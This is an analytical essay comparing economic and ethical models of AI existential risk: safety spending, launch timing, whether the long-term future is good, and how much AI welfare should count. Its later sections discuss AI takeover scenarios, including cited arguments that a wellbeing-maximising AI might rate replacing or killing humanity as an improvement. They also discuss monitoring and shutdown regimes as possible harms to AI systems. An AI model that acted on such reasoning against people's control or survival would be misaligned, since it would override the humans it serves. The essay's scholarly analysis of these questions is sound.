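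Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 points is a judgement. They defend it by saying that the package would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one out of 1,000 worlds like ours, and they think 0.5 points is more realistic. If only living Americans count, the package breaks even at 0.08 points, so their minimum of 0.1 leaves little room for error. That minimum also implies that early spending is very productive. On Jones's curve, $400 billion would remove about 0.5% of the total risk, whereas Shulman and Thornley expect it to remove over 5%.

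AI accounts for more than half of the risk in their estimate but at most $10 billion of the cost. On their figures, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.002 percentage points. The case for the AI spending is much stronger than for the whole package, and it doesn't depend on any view about future generations.

Another argument for leaving future generations out is that if their never existing would be an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice by the present generation would be justified. A government that took this seriously might pay researchers to abandon slightly risky technologies, build underground colonies to repopulate the Earth, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures, and voters would remove it from office. This objection shows that a democracy couldn't follow the total view, but not that the view is false.

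Shulman and Thornley would still let citizens pay for their moral commitments. If each American were willing to give $5 a year for the sake of the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild.

### Spending and waiting

Shulman and Thornley also say that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as one devoted to the long-term future. They argue that the best measures are justified under either policy, and that later measures achieve less because earlier ones have already removed much of the danger. For example, if safer research and pathogen monitoring would each halve a 1% risk, the first one adopted would remove 0.5 percentage points and the second only 0.25.

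We can test the claim by changing the number of future populations in Jones's spending model and Bostrom's timing model. The spending columns include all ten years of cost. The last column assumes that safety research lowers p by 10% a year, that each future person would live 1,400 years, and that humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes until the launch.

| Future populations counted | Best spending, p = 1% | Best spending, p = 20% | Best wait, p = 20% |
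|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23% of GDP | 8 months |
| One | 5% of GDP | 36% of GDP | 7 years |
| Ten | 27% of GDP | 55% of GDP | 21 years |
| 1.2 million | 97% of GDP | 99% of GDP | 29 years |

When p is 20%, the claim is fairly accurate for spending. People who care only about themselves would spend 23% of GDP, which would remove 80% of the risk that money can remove. Spending nearly everything would remove the other 20% but leave them destitute. When p is 1%, the claim fails because these people would spend nothing. It could still be true if the first few billion dollars are as productive as Shulman and Thornley believe.

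Whether future people count greatly affects how long to wait, even at a p of 20%. Counting one future population makes the best wait about ten times as long. This is because a delay deprives living people of their chance at a much longer life, while people born later lose almost nothing. The best wait levels off at about 30 years because humanity might destroy itself in some other way in the meantime. Safety research protects both present and future people, so whether future people count affects only how much of it to buy.

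Shulman and Thornley acknowledge the conflict in passing, saying that very cautious regulation could deprive present people of life-extending technologies. Their package avoids the conflict because none of the measures they price would delay a cure for ageing. Their conclusion that longtermism has only a limited role therefore doesn't extend to a long pause in AI.

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, the timing model discussed earlier, likewise implies that people who mainly value their own survival should accept more risk than humanity as a whole.

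### Longer lives or more people

The total view can also favour large risks. In Jones's example without discounting, doubling lifespans justified a 50% risk of extinction. If N people are born each year and each lives for L years at a constant level of welfare u, expected welfare is

(1 − p) × N × L × u

N × L is the number of people alive at any time, so the 50% comes entirely from a doubling of the population.

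Suppose instead that the Earth could support no more people than it does now, so that births had to fall by half. N × L would not change. On the total view, no risk would then be justified, because one person living for 200 years is no better than two people living for 100 years each.

Longer lifespans would greatly benefit the people alive when AI arrives. If everyone lives to exactly 100 and ages are evenly spread, the average person has 50 years left. Raising the lifespan to 200 gives them 150, so a person-affecting view would accept a risk of up to 67%, regardless of how many children were born afterwards. A critical-level view with a threshold of 50 years would also favour longer lives, and would accept a risk of up to 67% if births stayed the same and 33% if they halved.

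Jones uses the example to show that longtermists might tolerate huge risks for the sake of longer lives, but this is true only of those who expect longer lives to mean more people. Birth rates have been falling in much of the world as lives have grown longer, so an analyst who uses the 50% figure should say what would happen to births.

### Bostrom's choice of the living

Bostrom noted in 2003 that the person-affecting view leads to a different conclusion from the total view. Someone who holds the person-affecting view must weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people now alive will die of old age before the benefits arrive, and should therefore put more emphasis on speed. His 2026 paper develops this argument in detail.

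Bostrom's general defence is that his models isolate one set of considerations. He added in reply to commenters that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, though he thinks it may deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which several moral theories share the decision. He also argued that governments act more as if they served existing citizens than all possible future people equally, since they spend far more on present amenities than on nuclear waste or the climate.

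Bostrom's critics answered that living people also don't want the world to end. One commenter imagined that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out a happy life. Almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, yet a calculation that counts only the welfare of the living would show little harm. Another commenter objected to Bostrom's comparison of launching superintelligence with risky surgery, because a failed operation kills only the patient, while a failed launch would also prevent every later generation from existing.

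One critic exaggerated in saying that the same reasoning would have required every earlier generation to stake everything on a tiny chance of immortality. With 1,400 years to gain and 40 to lose, the formula rejects any gamble with less than a 3% chance of success. But it would have favored a medieval king risking everyone's life for a 10% chance of finding an elixir with the same benefit. There would have been a 90% chance that everyone died and no later generations existed.

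The evidence on how much living people care about later generations is mixed. A commenter who defended the paper cited falling birth rates and a survey in which most people did not consider extinction uniquely bad. Shulman and Thornley report that only 23% of respondents in that survey judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. Anyone who expects AI to make life wonderful already believes what the last group was asked to suppose, so the 77% seems the most relevant figure, though it doesn't show how much those respondents would give up for later generations.

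Another commenter on Bostrom's paper calculated how much longer people could wait to launch if they gave up some of their own life expectancy for future generations. If p starts at 20% and safety research lowers it by 10% a year, the selfish choice is to wait eight months, which gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they gave up a tenth of that, leaving 1,008 years, they could wait 11 years, and p at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. But the loss would fall very unevenly, because about 8% of the people now alive would die during the wait at today's death rate, or 24% at the higher rate that Bostrom uses.

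## Whether the long-term future is good or bad

Counting future people strengthens the case for preventing extinction only if their lives would be good on balance. If the expected value of the future is negative, the long-run effects count against preventing extinction. Analyses that count the far future usually take for granted that it would be good, but Forethought, a research group that studies how AI could shape the long-term future, states this assumption openly in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025).

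### When the sign changes

Suppose the long-term future has a chance q of being good, with a value of +1, and is otherwise bad, with a value of −k. (This q is a probability, not the quality weight in Bostrom's model.) Its expected value is

q − (1 − q) × k

which is negative if

k > q/(1 − q)

| Chance of a good future (q) | Sign changes when k passes | Expected value, k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
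| 50% | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −4.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.6 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The size of k depends on how much suffering a bad future would contain and on how heavily suffering counts relative to happiness. In a footnote to Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill estimates that suffering counts about 4 to 10 times as much as happiness, after allowing for uncertainty between moral views. If a bad future contained as much suffering as a good one contained happiness, q would have to be above 80% with a weight of 4, or above 91% with a weight of 10. If the bad future contained only a tenth as much suffering, k would be at most 1, and any q above 50% would be enough.

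In the earlier example with ten billion people alive and 30 billion to come, lowering p by one percentage point was worth eight billion years of life to the living and 33 billion to later people. If q is 80% and k is 4, the expected benefit to later people is zero. If q stays at 80% and k rises above 5.2, the expected harm to later people outweighs the benefit to the living. With 30 trillion later people, this happens once k passes 4.001, so the interests of the living barely affect the answer.

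Negative values also reverse the risk cutoff. Suppose the world with successful AI is worth −100, because AI helps a bad civilisation spread, and the world without it is worth −60. The formula 1 − V₀/V₁ still gives 40%, but going ahead is now better only if p is above 40%, because a catastrophe, worth zero, is the best possible outcome. Hardly anyone would act on this, and most moral views forbid risking everyone's lives to stop bad lives from coming later. But an analyst who didn't check the signs would wrongly conclude that going ahead is better when p is below 40%.

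### Why it might be good

The main argument for optimism is that people pursue what they value, and technology makes them better at it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, ask how the values of whoever controls the future will compare with the values we would hold after careful reflection. The two might agree, be unrelated, or be exact opposites. There are vastly more ways for values to be unrelated than to be opposite, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz think a future devoted to what we would find terrible is very unlikely.

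The argument is weaker for side effects. Factory-farmed animals suffer even though farmers only want cheap meat. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that deliberate effort is much more efficient than accident, so people who set out to create very happy minds might produce more happiness than everyone else's indifference produces suffering. This requires those people to control a fair share of resources.

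Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that a minority without such a share might still get what it wants by paying others. For example, if treating digital minds well is cheap, people who care about them could pay everyone else to do it.

Simply projecting today's world into space gives no clear answer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge human lives to be mostly good, lives on factory farms to be mostly bad, and the lives of small wild animals to be possibly bad. Their model gives a positive total if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and a negative total if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. An insect with a millionth of a person's neurons counts for a millionth of a person under the first rule and a thousandth under the second, so its suffering matters a thousand times more under the second. Nobody knows which rule is right, if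 either is.

### Why it might be bad

Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, is more pessimistic. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), Anthis accepts that violence, disease and poverty have fallen, but points out that this progress has mostly benefited humans. Most minds in the far future may be small, strange and powerless, more like farmed animals than citizens. People might create digital minds as workers, experimental subjects or characters in war games, and give their suffering no more thought than they now give the suffering of chickens.

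Conflict could also lead one side to cause suffering deliberately. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over resources. *Convergence and Compromise* treats such threats as a serious problem for its optimistic view of trade, because carrying out even a few could destroy much of the future's value if suffering counts heavily. Anthis replies on the optimists' behalf that threats may rarely need to be carried out, and that societies could commit in advance to ignoring them.

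Some authors think suffering tends to be more intense than happiness. The Center for Reducing Suffering offers an evolutionary explanation. An animal that dies loses all its future chances to reproduce, while a single success gains it only one, so avoiding the worst outcomes mattered more to our ancestors than achieving the best ones. It is less clear that the intensity of feelings follows the same pattern. Designers of digital minds also wouldn't have to copy this pattern, so the argument applies better to wild animals than to a future full of digital minds.

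Other authors make the moral claim that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* criticizes MacAskill for hardly addressing this possibility in an earlier book. On such a view, k has no upper limit, and any realistic chance of extreme suffering makes the future's expected value negative. This claim is much stronger than the claim that suffering counts four or ten times as much as happiness, and no evidence about how the future will go could refute it.

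Anthis scored the arguments on both sides and added up the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. These percentages describe how the answer varies with the scores and the method of adding them, so an analyst can't use them as q. They do suggest that confidence in a highly positive future depends on leaving some of the arguments out. (Derek Parfit, one of the most influential philosophers of population ethics, also asked whether the good in all of history would outweigh the bad. According to Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, his discussion was brief and inconclusive, though he leaned towards yes.)

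### Why sign matters more than size

Analysts who agree that the long-term future is good, but disagree about whether it holds ten billion lives or ten quadrillion, all favor policies that prevent extinction and differ only about how much to spend on them. Analysts who think the future will be bad conclude that the same policies do harm.

Good and bad possibilities also cancel, so the expected value can be close to zero even when the stakes are enormous. With k of 4, it is −0.05 at a q of 79%, zero at 80% and +0.05 at 81%. In the example with 30 trillion later people, safety work that lowers p by one percentage point would be worth about 33 trillion years if the future were certain to be good. Nobody can estimate q to within one percentage point, yet a one-point change in q changes the value of that work by about 1.65 trillion years, some 200 times what the work is worth to everyone now alive.

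Bostrom's 2003 paper concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Delay and extinction each lose a fraction of the same future, so reducing that future's expected value does not change the ratio between the two losses. The figure would hold even if uncertainty about whether the future is good or bad removed 99% of the expected value. If the expected value fell below zero, however, both delay and extinction would count as gains.

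### Leaving the decision to later generations

One response is that survival keeps options open. If our descendants find that settling space would do more harm than good, they can decide against it, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. Suppose they would prevent a share s of the bad futures in this way. The sign then changes only when

k > q/((1 − q) × (1 − s))

If q is 80%, preventing half of the bad futures raises the threshold from 4 to 8, but preventing a tenth of them raises it only to 4.4.

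Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect s to be small because the worst futures are probably controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not want to stop. When they modelled a future whose value was 90% likely to lie between −0.9 and 0.9, the option to stop was worth only 0.07. Anthis adds that the argument is circular because it assumes humanity will use its options well, which is what pessimists doubt. He also doubts that a civilisation already sending self-copying probes to other stars could call them back.

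Option value is a better argument for delaying AI than for survival as such, because people can end a pause when they have learned enough. If q is 80% and k is 5, the future has an expected value of −0.2. A delay that let people recognise and avoid half of the bad futures would raise this to 0.3. For that to happen, people would have to learn something about how AI would shape the future, and whoever controlled the launch would have to act on it. A pause spent only on making AI obey its owners might lower p without making the future any better.

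The case for survival also depends on what would replace humanity. MacAskill and his co-author think that if only humans died out, another species would more likely than not evolve a civilisation on Earth. If all intelligent life from Earth disappeared, they put the chance that aliens would settle the stars humans could have settled at roughly even. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that pessimists about humanity should be even more pessimistic about these successors, because their values would probably be further from ours.

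Suppose k is 5, so that a human future with a q of 80% is worth −0.2. Suppose also that a replacement civilisation would have a q of 70%, so that its future would be worth −0.8. If there is a 50% chance that this civilisation appears after human extinction, extinction is worth −0.4, and survival is better even though both values are negative. For an optimist with a k of 1, the same possibility lowers the value of survival relative to extinction from 0.6 to 0.4. After an AI catastrophe, the replacement might be the AI itself, whose world could also be good or bad.

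### Improving the future as well as extending it

Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), the series of essays that MacAskill leads, argues that people concerned with the long term have concentrated too much on survival. It approximates the value of the future as

S × F

where S is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century and F is the expected value of the future if we do. F is a share of the value of a "best feasible" future, one better than 99.99% of the possibilities.

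MacAskill illustrates this with an S of 80% and an F of 10%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20 percentage points to S, which is worth 0.2 × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible future. Raising F to 100% would be worth 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

The comparison measures how much room there is for improvement, not how much a year's work would achieve. MacAskill considers this limitation the strongest objection to his view. Laboratories and governments can fund research to prevent an AI takeover, but better rules for digital minds or for dividing up space would need wide agreement. He concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in value, while *The Case for Trying to Make Good Futures Better* ranks additional work on improving the future above additional work on reducing existential risk.

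His low figure for F comes partly from the idea that a great future requires getting many things right at once. One of the essays, *No Easy Eutopia*, multiplies several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 3% of the maximum. But this average has to be positive, because no factor can be negative. If one factor were equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the average would be zero.

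Raising F does good whether F is positive or negative, but raising S does good only if F is positive. An increase in F from −10% to −5%, for example, does as much good as one from 5% to 10%. Optimists and pessimists about the long-term future therefore both have reason to support measures to prevent cruelty to digital minds or to stop one group from seizing permanent control.

Even a positive average for F isn't quite enough to show that reducing existential risk is good. The supplement to the essays describes two equally likely worlds. A well-run world has an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, and a badly run one has an F of 1% and a 38% risk. If safety work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that this happens in the badly run world, because most catastrophes occur there. The future it saves is therefore worth 1.9% on average, rather than the 10% average F of the two worlds.

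If F in the badly run world were −3% instead, the average of the two worlds would still be 8%, but the futures that safety work saved would be worth −1.9% on average. That value would be negative whenever F in the badly run world was below −1%. This assumes that safety work removes the same fraction of the risk in both worlds and does nothing else. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that efforts to prevent extinction often promote cooperation and peace too, which could make badly run worlds better.

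### When nobody can say which way an effect goes

All these calculations need a value for q, and there may be no good reason to choose one value over another. If the evidence supports anything from 70% to 90%, and k is 4, the expected value of the future could be anywhere from −0.5 to +0.5. Taking the midpoint, zero, would make the decision depend only on the interests of people alive now, but an analyst who thinks no point in the range is better supported than another can't justify that choice. For that analyst, a benefit of eight billion years to the living doesn't settle the decision, because the effect on the long-term future might be trillions of years better or worse.

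MacAskill reports that many people working to prevent astronomical suffering have concluded that they are "clueless" about how to do it. Efforts to improve the future therefore still face this problem, although it is at least clear what would count as an improvement.

A related worry is that the effects of today's actions fade. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, builds two models in which it is harder to make a predictable difference to the more distant future. If later events have a 1% chance each year of wiping out an improvement, it lasts 100 years on average, or 100,000 years if the chance is 0.001%. MacAskill replies that some events in the near future will have lasting and predictable effects. The creation of an AI that locked in its makers' values could be one. Such an event would make early action more valuable if people know which values are good, and more dangerous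 if they don't.

### Which AI analyses depend on the sign

| Analysis | Whose welfare counts | Would a bad long-term future change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2026), on when to launch | People now alive | No |
| Jones, on safety spending, main results | People now alive | No |
| The same, with future populations added | Later people too | Yes |
| Shulman and Thornley, benefits to living Americans | People now alive | No |
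| Jones, on whether to use AI | Later people too, discounted | Partly |
| Growiec and Prettner | Later people too, discounted | Partly |
| Bostrom (2003), on delay | Everyone, undiscounted | Yes |

Some of the most useful results don't depend on whether the long-term future is good or bad. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI safety is justified in most of his scenarios, even when future generations are given no weight. Someone who is pessimistic about the far future can still accept that living people should pay this much for their own safety, but anyone who counts later people would have to weigh this against the long-run effects.

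Discounting partly protects a cost-benefit analysis from uncertainty about whether the distant future is good or bad. If welfare is constant over time, the years more than a century away supply 14% of the total at the 2% discount rate in Jones's *A.I. Dilemma*, but 58% at his alternative rate of 0.55%. Neither Jones nor Growiec and Prettner allow for a bad future, since both set the value of life above zero and let rising consumption increase it. In one of Growiec and Prettner's cases, the planner gives up a substantial share of consumption to avoid an extinction risk that never exceeds one in a million, especially if the discount rate is low and AI brings fast growth. The planner does this largely for the sake of the distant future, and would give up less, or nothing, if that future might be bad.

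Leaving out later people protects an analysis from the possibility of a bad future only if the miserable ones are left out too. Many people who see no value in creating happy lives still think it wrong to create miserable ones, a combination philosophers call the Asymmetry. On that view, a bad future counts against survival, but a good one doesn't count in its favor. In the example with 30 billion later people and a q of 80%, preventing extinction would then do more harm than good if k exceeded 1.2, compared with 5.2 on the total view.

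Bostrom's 2026 model is also sensitive to the chance that life after AI is bad for people now alive, because in the model they live 1,400 more years if AI succeeds. Suppose successful AI had a 20% chance of trapping them in bad lives, and each bad year cancelled out three good ones. The expected value of the 1,400 years would fall to that of 280 good years, and the risk cutoff would fall from 97% to 86%. If each bad year cancelled out four good ones, no risk would be worth taking.

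## Counting the welfare of AI systems

An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, but AI systems that took over the world would probably build one of their own. As *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out, the alternative to a human future is then an AI future and not an empty universe. The loss from a takeover is the difference between the two:

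loss = V₁ − λ × A

V₁ is still the value of a successful, human-led future. A is the total welfare of the AI systems that replace it, and λ is how much a unit of their welfare counts compared with a unit of human welfare. The table shows the loss when V₁ is 100.

| Moral weight (λ) | A = 100 | A = 200 | A = −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
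| 1 | 0 | −100 | 200 |

Giving more weight to the welfare of AI systems shrinks the loss from an AI takeover if those systems have good lives, and can turn it into a gain. If they suffer, the added weight makes a takeover worse than an empty universe.

The risk cutoff follows directly. Since λ × A is what a catastrophe leaves behind, the earlier formula simplifies to

cutoff = (V₁ − V₀)/loss

If V₀ is 60, the cutoff is 80% for a loss of 50, 40% for a loss of 100 and 20% for a loss of 200. If the loss is 40 or less, any risk is acceptable, because a takeover is no worse than doing without AI. Halving the loss also halves the value of reducing p by one percentage point.

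Some AI catastrophes would leave no civilisation behind. If someone used AI to make a pathogen that killed everyone, there might be no AI systems able to carry on. If half of all AI catastrophes left no civilisation behind, the average loss with an A of 100 and a λ of 0.5 would be 75 instead of 50.

Analysts also risk counting a good takeover twice. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that human disempowerment is less bad if we are optimistic about the future that misaligned systems would create. If people survived and that future was good enough, the takeover might not count as an existential catastrophe. An analyst can leave such outcomes out of p, or keep them in p and give them a positive value, but not both.

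### Parasites and successors

Catalini, Hui and Wu put a weight of this kind into an economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They write total welfare as

∫ e^(−rt) × [U(C) + λ × V(X)] dt

where r is the discount rate, U(C) is the welfare people get from their consumption, and V(X) is the utility of the AI systems. X is the amount of AI activity that uses up resources without serving human intentions. It equals the total amount of AI labour, multiplied by the share that people cannot reliably check and by how far the systems have drifted from what people want. If people can check 60% of the work and the systems are 75% aligned, X is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10% of all AI labour.

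AI consumption (X) competes with human consumption for the same output, and whether it is waste depends on λ, the weight given to AI welfare. When λ is 0, which Catalini and his co-authors call the Parasite View, AI is only a tool and society should keep X as small as possible. When λ is 1, which they call the Successor View, AI systems are humanity's descendants and their consumption is an inheritance. Even a collapse of human consumption is then acceptable if the AI systems gain enough. Suppose AI systems divert enough resources that human welfare falls from 10 to 4 while AI welfare rises from 0 to 8. Total welfare goes from 10 to 4 + 8λ, which is an improvement only if λ is above 0.75.

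The equation makes the moral choice explicit, which few economic models do, but it measures AI welfare by the resources that AI systems use. The paper's examples of X include code with hidden security flaws and a hedge fund that conceals its risks. We have no obvious reason to think that a program enjoys writing flawed code. V(X) could therefore be zero even for someone who would welcome AI successors, and it could be negative if the systems suffer.

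Catalini and his co-authors hope that enhancing human abilities might make the choice unnecessary, because enhanced people and advanced AI would understand the world in the same way. They concede that this wouldn't guarantee shared goals.

### Whether an unaligned AI's future could be good

The forum essay gives several reasons to expect a positive A. Many people believe that both humans and octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor was a flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each, it may not be rare. Most theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and computers could process information in the same ways as brains. Finally, an AI might enjoy achieving even a pointless goal. The essay compares an AI that wants paperclips to a person who wants a luxury wristwatch, whose satisfaction matters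 morally even though the watch itself has little moral importance.

AI systems learn from human writing, so their values may resemble ours more than a random alien's would. Some people also appeal to the golden rule, arguing that if we would want an alien civilisation to show concern for us even if it found our values strange, perhaps we should show the same concern for an AI.

Paul Christiano, quoted in the essay, thinks people who welcome AI descendants are picturing children. He thinks it is just as accurate to picture corporations, such as an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximising something like profit. That might be valuable, but it isn't obvious.

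The main difficulty is that an AI's own happiness is different from what it wants to create. A single conscious AI could be content while it turned galaxies into paperclips. A commenter on *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* argues that most futures under one dominant AI would waste almost all resources in this way. If V₁ is 100 and the AI uses 1% as many resources for happy minds as people would have, A is about 1, even if each mind counts as much as a person.

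The forum essay replies that people might not create many happy minds either. Few people are total utilitarians. Most want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families, and they usually create other conscious creatures for another purpose, such as producing meat. This reply lowers V₁ rather than raising A. If people would use only 2% of the available resources for happy minds and an AI would use 1%, a takeover would halve a much smaller total.

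The essay concludes from these arguments that aligning AI is plausibly close to neutral for a total utilitarian. This conclusion is too strong, because having only weak reasons to think that V₁ is larger or smaller than A is not evidence that they are equal, and a few people who deliberately created happy minds could make V₁ much larger. The essay still supports alignment because alignment would help people alive today. According to the essay, human extinction would be bad mainly because everyone would die, and it would not be far worse than everyone dying of old age over several decades.

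A could also be negative. Pain guides behaviour, which is probably why it evolved. An AI indifferent to suffering might build worker systems that feel pain if pain made them more efficient. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin warn that digital minds could suffer, and note that electronic circuits are so fast that one such mind could conceivably have many lifetimes of experience in a few hours. This speed could make A a very large positive or negative number.

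### When replacing people looks like an improvement

The loss turns negative if the AI systems would have more welfare than the people they replaced, after applying λ. *Absolutist AI* (2023) discusses super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into wellbeing much more efficiently than humans. An AI trained to maximise wellbeing might rate replacing humanity with them as a substantial improvement.

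*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes the most extreme version. If only pleasure matters, a superintelligence has strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it can reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. It would kill everyone in the process, because human brains produce far less pleasure than the same matter could if it were rearranged.

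Bostrom has suggested a compromise in which people keep our galaxy and about a hundred billion other galaxies are used to produce pleasure. On the hedonist's own accounting, this gives up roughly one part in a hundred billion of the total pleasure. A future that kept people alive could therefore be almost as good, so a negative loss doesn't show that human extinction is worth accepting. *Absolutist AI* adds the procedural objection that we don't let elected officials maximise expected value without constraints, and that similar limits should apply to anyone who builds technology that affects all of humanity.

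### Digital minds under human control

People might create digital minds too, as companions, workers or descendants. Write H for human welfare in a successful future and B for the welfare of the digital minds in it. V₁ is then H + λ × B, and the loss from a takeover becomes

loss = H + λ × (B − A)

Giving AI systems more weight makes a takeover less bad only if digital minds would be better off after it than under human control. In the table, H is 100.

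| Welfare of digital minds | Loss if λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 under humans, 100 after a takeover | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 300 under humans, 100 after a takeover | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| −100 under humans, 100 after a takeover | 100 | 0 | −100 |

Someone who cares about digital minds could be more worried about an AI takeover than someone who doesn't, provided people would treat those minds well.

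Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and other experts. Respondents rated the total welfare they expected digital minds to have ten years after the first one is created, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median answer was 5, one point above neutral, but 20% of those who answered expected a negative total. The optimists thought that developers might design digital minds to be happy, perhaps because happy ones would work or sell better. The pessimists expected people to treat digital minds as tools, and worried that they would suffer during training.

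Safety measures may harm AI systems. Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2024) that it would be extremely hard to avoid both building dangerous AI and mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration. Suppose that H is 100, A and B are zero, and p is 30%. A strict system of monitoring and shutdowns lowers p to 29% but makes digital minds slightly unhappy, so B falls to −2. The expected value changes from 70 to 0.71 × (100 − 2λ), so the system is worthwhile only if λ is below about 0.7. Some experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed instead expected safety and good treatment of AI to support each other, since people would have less need to coerce an AI that shared their goals.

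Nobody knows whether any AI system has welfare. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that we may never find out, but that it is reasonable to give at least some credence to the idea that certain current systems do. An analyst can account for this uncertainty by multiplying λ by the probability that the systems have welfare. A 10% chance that an AI's experiences are real and matter as much as ours gives a λ of 0.1. This is an average, and the true λ in this example is either 0 or 1, depending on whether the systems have welfare.

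### How many there may be, and how soon

The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey, which took place in early 2025, put the chance that someone will create a digital mind at 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. (These are medians, and the survey counted only computer systems with subjective experience and roughly as much capacity for welfare as a human, or more.)

They expected very fast growth afterwards. Assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and arrives by 2040, the median expert thought that digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as

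- 1,000 humans after one year,
- a million after two years,
- a billion after five years, and
- a trillion after ten years.

The main reason is that software is easy to copy. A company that could afford to train one digital mind could probably run thousands or millions of them on the same computers. According to one calculation in the responses, there might be enough computing power for a trillion digital minds when the first one appears, if each needs about as much as a human brain.

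A 40% chance of a digital mind by 2040, combined with an even chance of reaching the last step within ten years, gives roughly a 20% chance that by 2050 digital minds will have the welfare capacity of a trillion people, about 120 times today's population. Even with a λ of 0.01, they would count as much as ten billion people. But a minority of the experts expected much slower growth, which raised the average time to reach a trillion to almost 500 years, excluding those who answered "never". Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who already thought digital minds likely or important. And because welfare capacity is only how well or badly a mind's life could go, these digital minds would add nothing to B if their lives were neutral.

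In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts AI systems that look like candidates for moral concern, which avoids the question of whether they are conscious. To be counted, a system needs several of five observable traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. Shiller makes one estimate from how people might use such systems and another from how much computing power might be available.

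| Estimate for 2035 | Digital minds |
|---|---|
| From likely uses, median | 253 million |
| From likely uses, 97.5th percentile | 20 billion |
| From computing power, if 0.01% of a moderate supply goes to them | 532 million |
| From computing power, if 0.1% of a larger supply goes to them | 14 billion |

Shiller expects people's interest in machines with personalities, and their comfort with them, to limit the number of these machines more than computing power does. If people dislike them, companies may use tools without personalities to do the same work.

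Headcounts can mislead, because many of these systems would be idle most of the time. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend would be active for six hours a week. If all 253 million systems were virtual friends, their total active hours would equal the waking hours of about 14 million people. But a system that ran faster than a brain might fit more experience into each hour.

Both sets of forecasts are mainly about B. Shiller assumes that digital minds will serve human needs, at least in the near future, and most of the experts expected companies to produce them. An AI that had taken over would not need to serve customers, so the forecasts are of little use for estimating how many digital minds it would create.

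### What published analyses leave out

Bostrom sets digital minds aside in his 2026 paper. He lists them with aliens and infinite ethics as "arcane" considerations that he thinks are important but would obscure simpler points. In his model, a failed launch kills everyone immediately and leaves nothing of value.

Leaving out digital minds fits Bostrom's person-affecting view, which would exclude most of them anyway because they don't exist yet. Counting them could easily change the result. Bostrom values a world without AI at 40 more years of life for each of 8.2 billion people, or about 330 billion years in total. If a takeover produced 3.3 billion digital minds that each had the equivalent of 100 good human years, it would be worth as much as a world without AI, and the formula would favour launching at any value of p.

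Most economic models also leave out the welfare of AI systems without discussing the choice. Growiec and Prettner set welfare after a misaligned takeover to zero, and Jones's models count only people. Bostrom summarises earlier models by Jones, Aschenbrenner, Binder and Houlden in a footnote, and none of the summaries mentions the welfare of AI systems.

We can account for the value of the AI civilisation that a takeover would leave behind by dividing a published cutoff by 1 − d, where d is that value as a share of V₁.

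| Published cutoff | d = −100% | d = 0 | d = 50% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 10% growth, γ = 2 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 10% | 49% |
| Jones, 10% growth and half the death rate, γ = 2 | 15% | 29% | 58% | Any risk |

This correction changes the cutoff by a factor of about two, unless the analyst is confident that a takeover would preserve most of the value of a human-led future. Changing γ from 1 to 2 has a larger effect.

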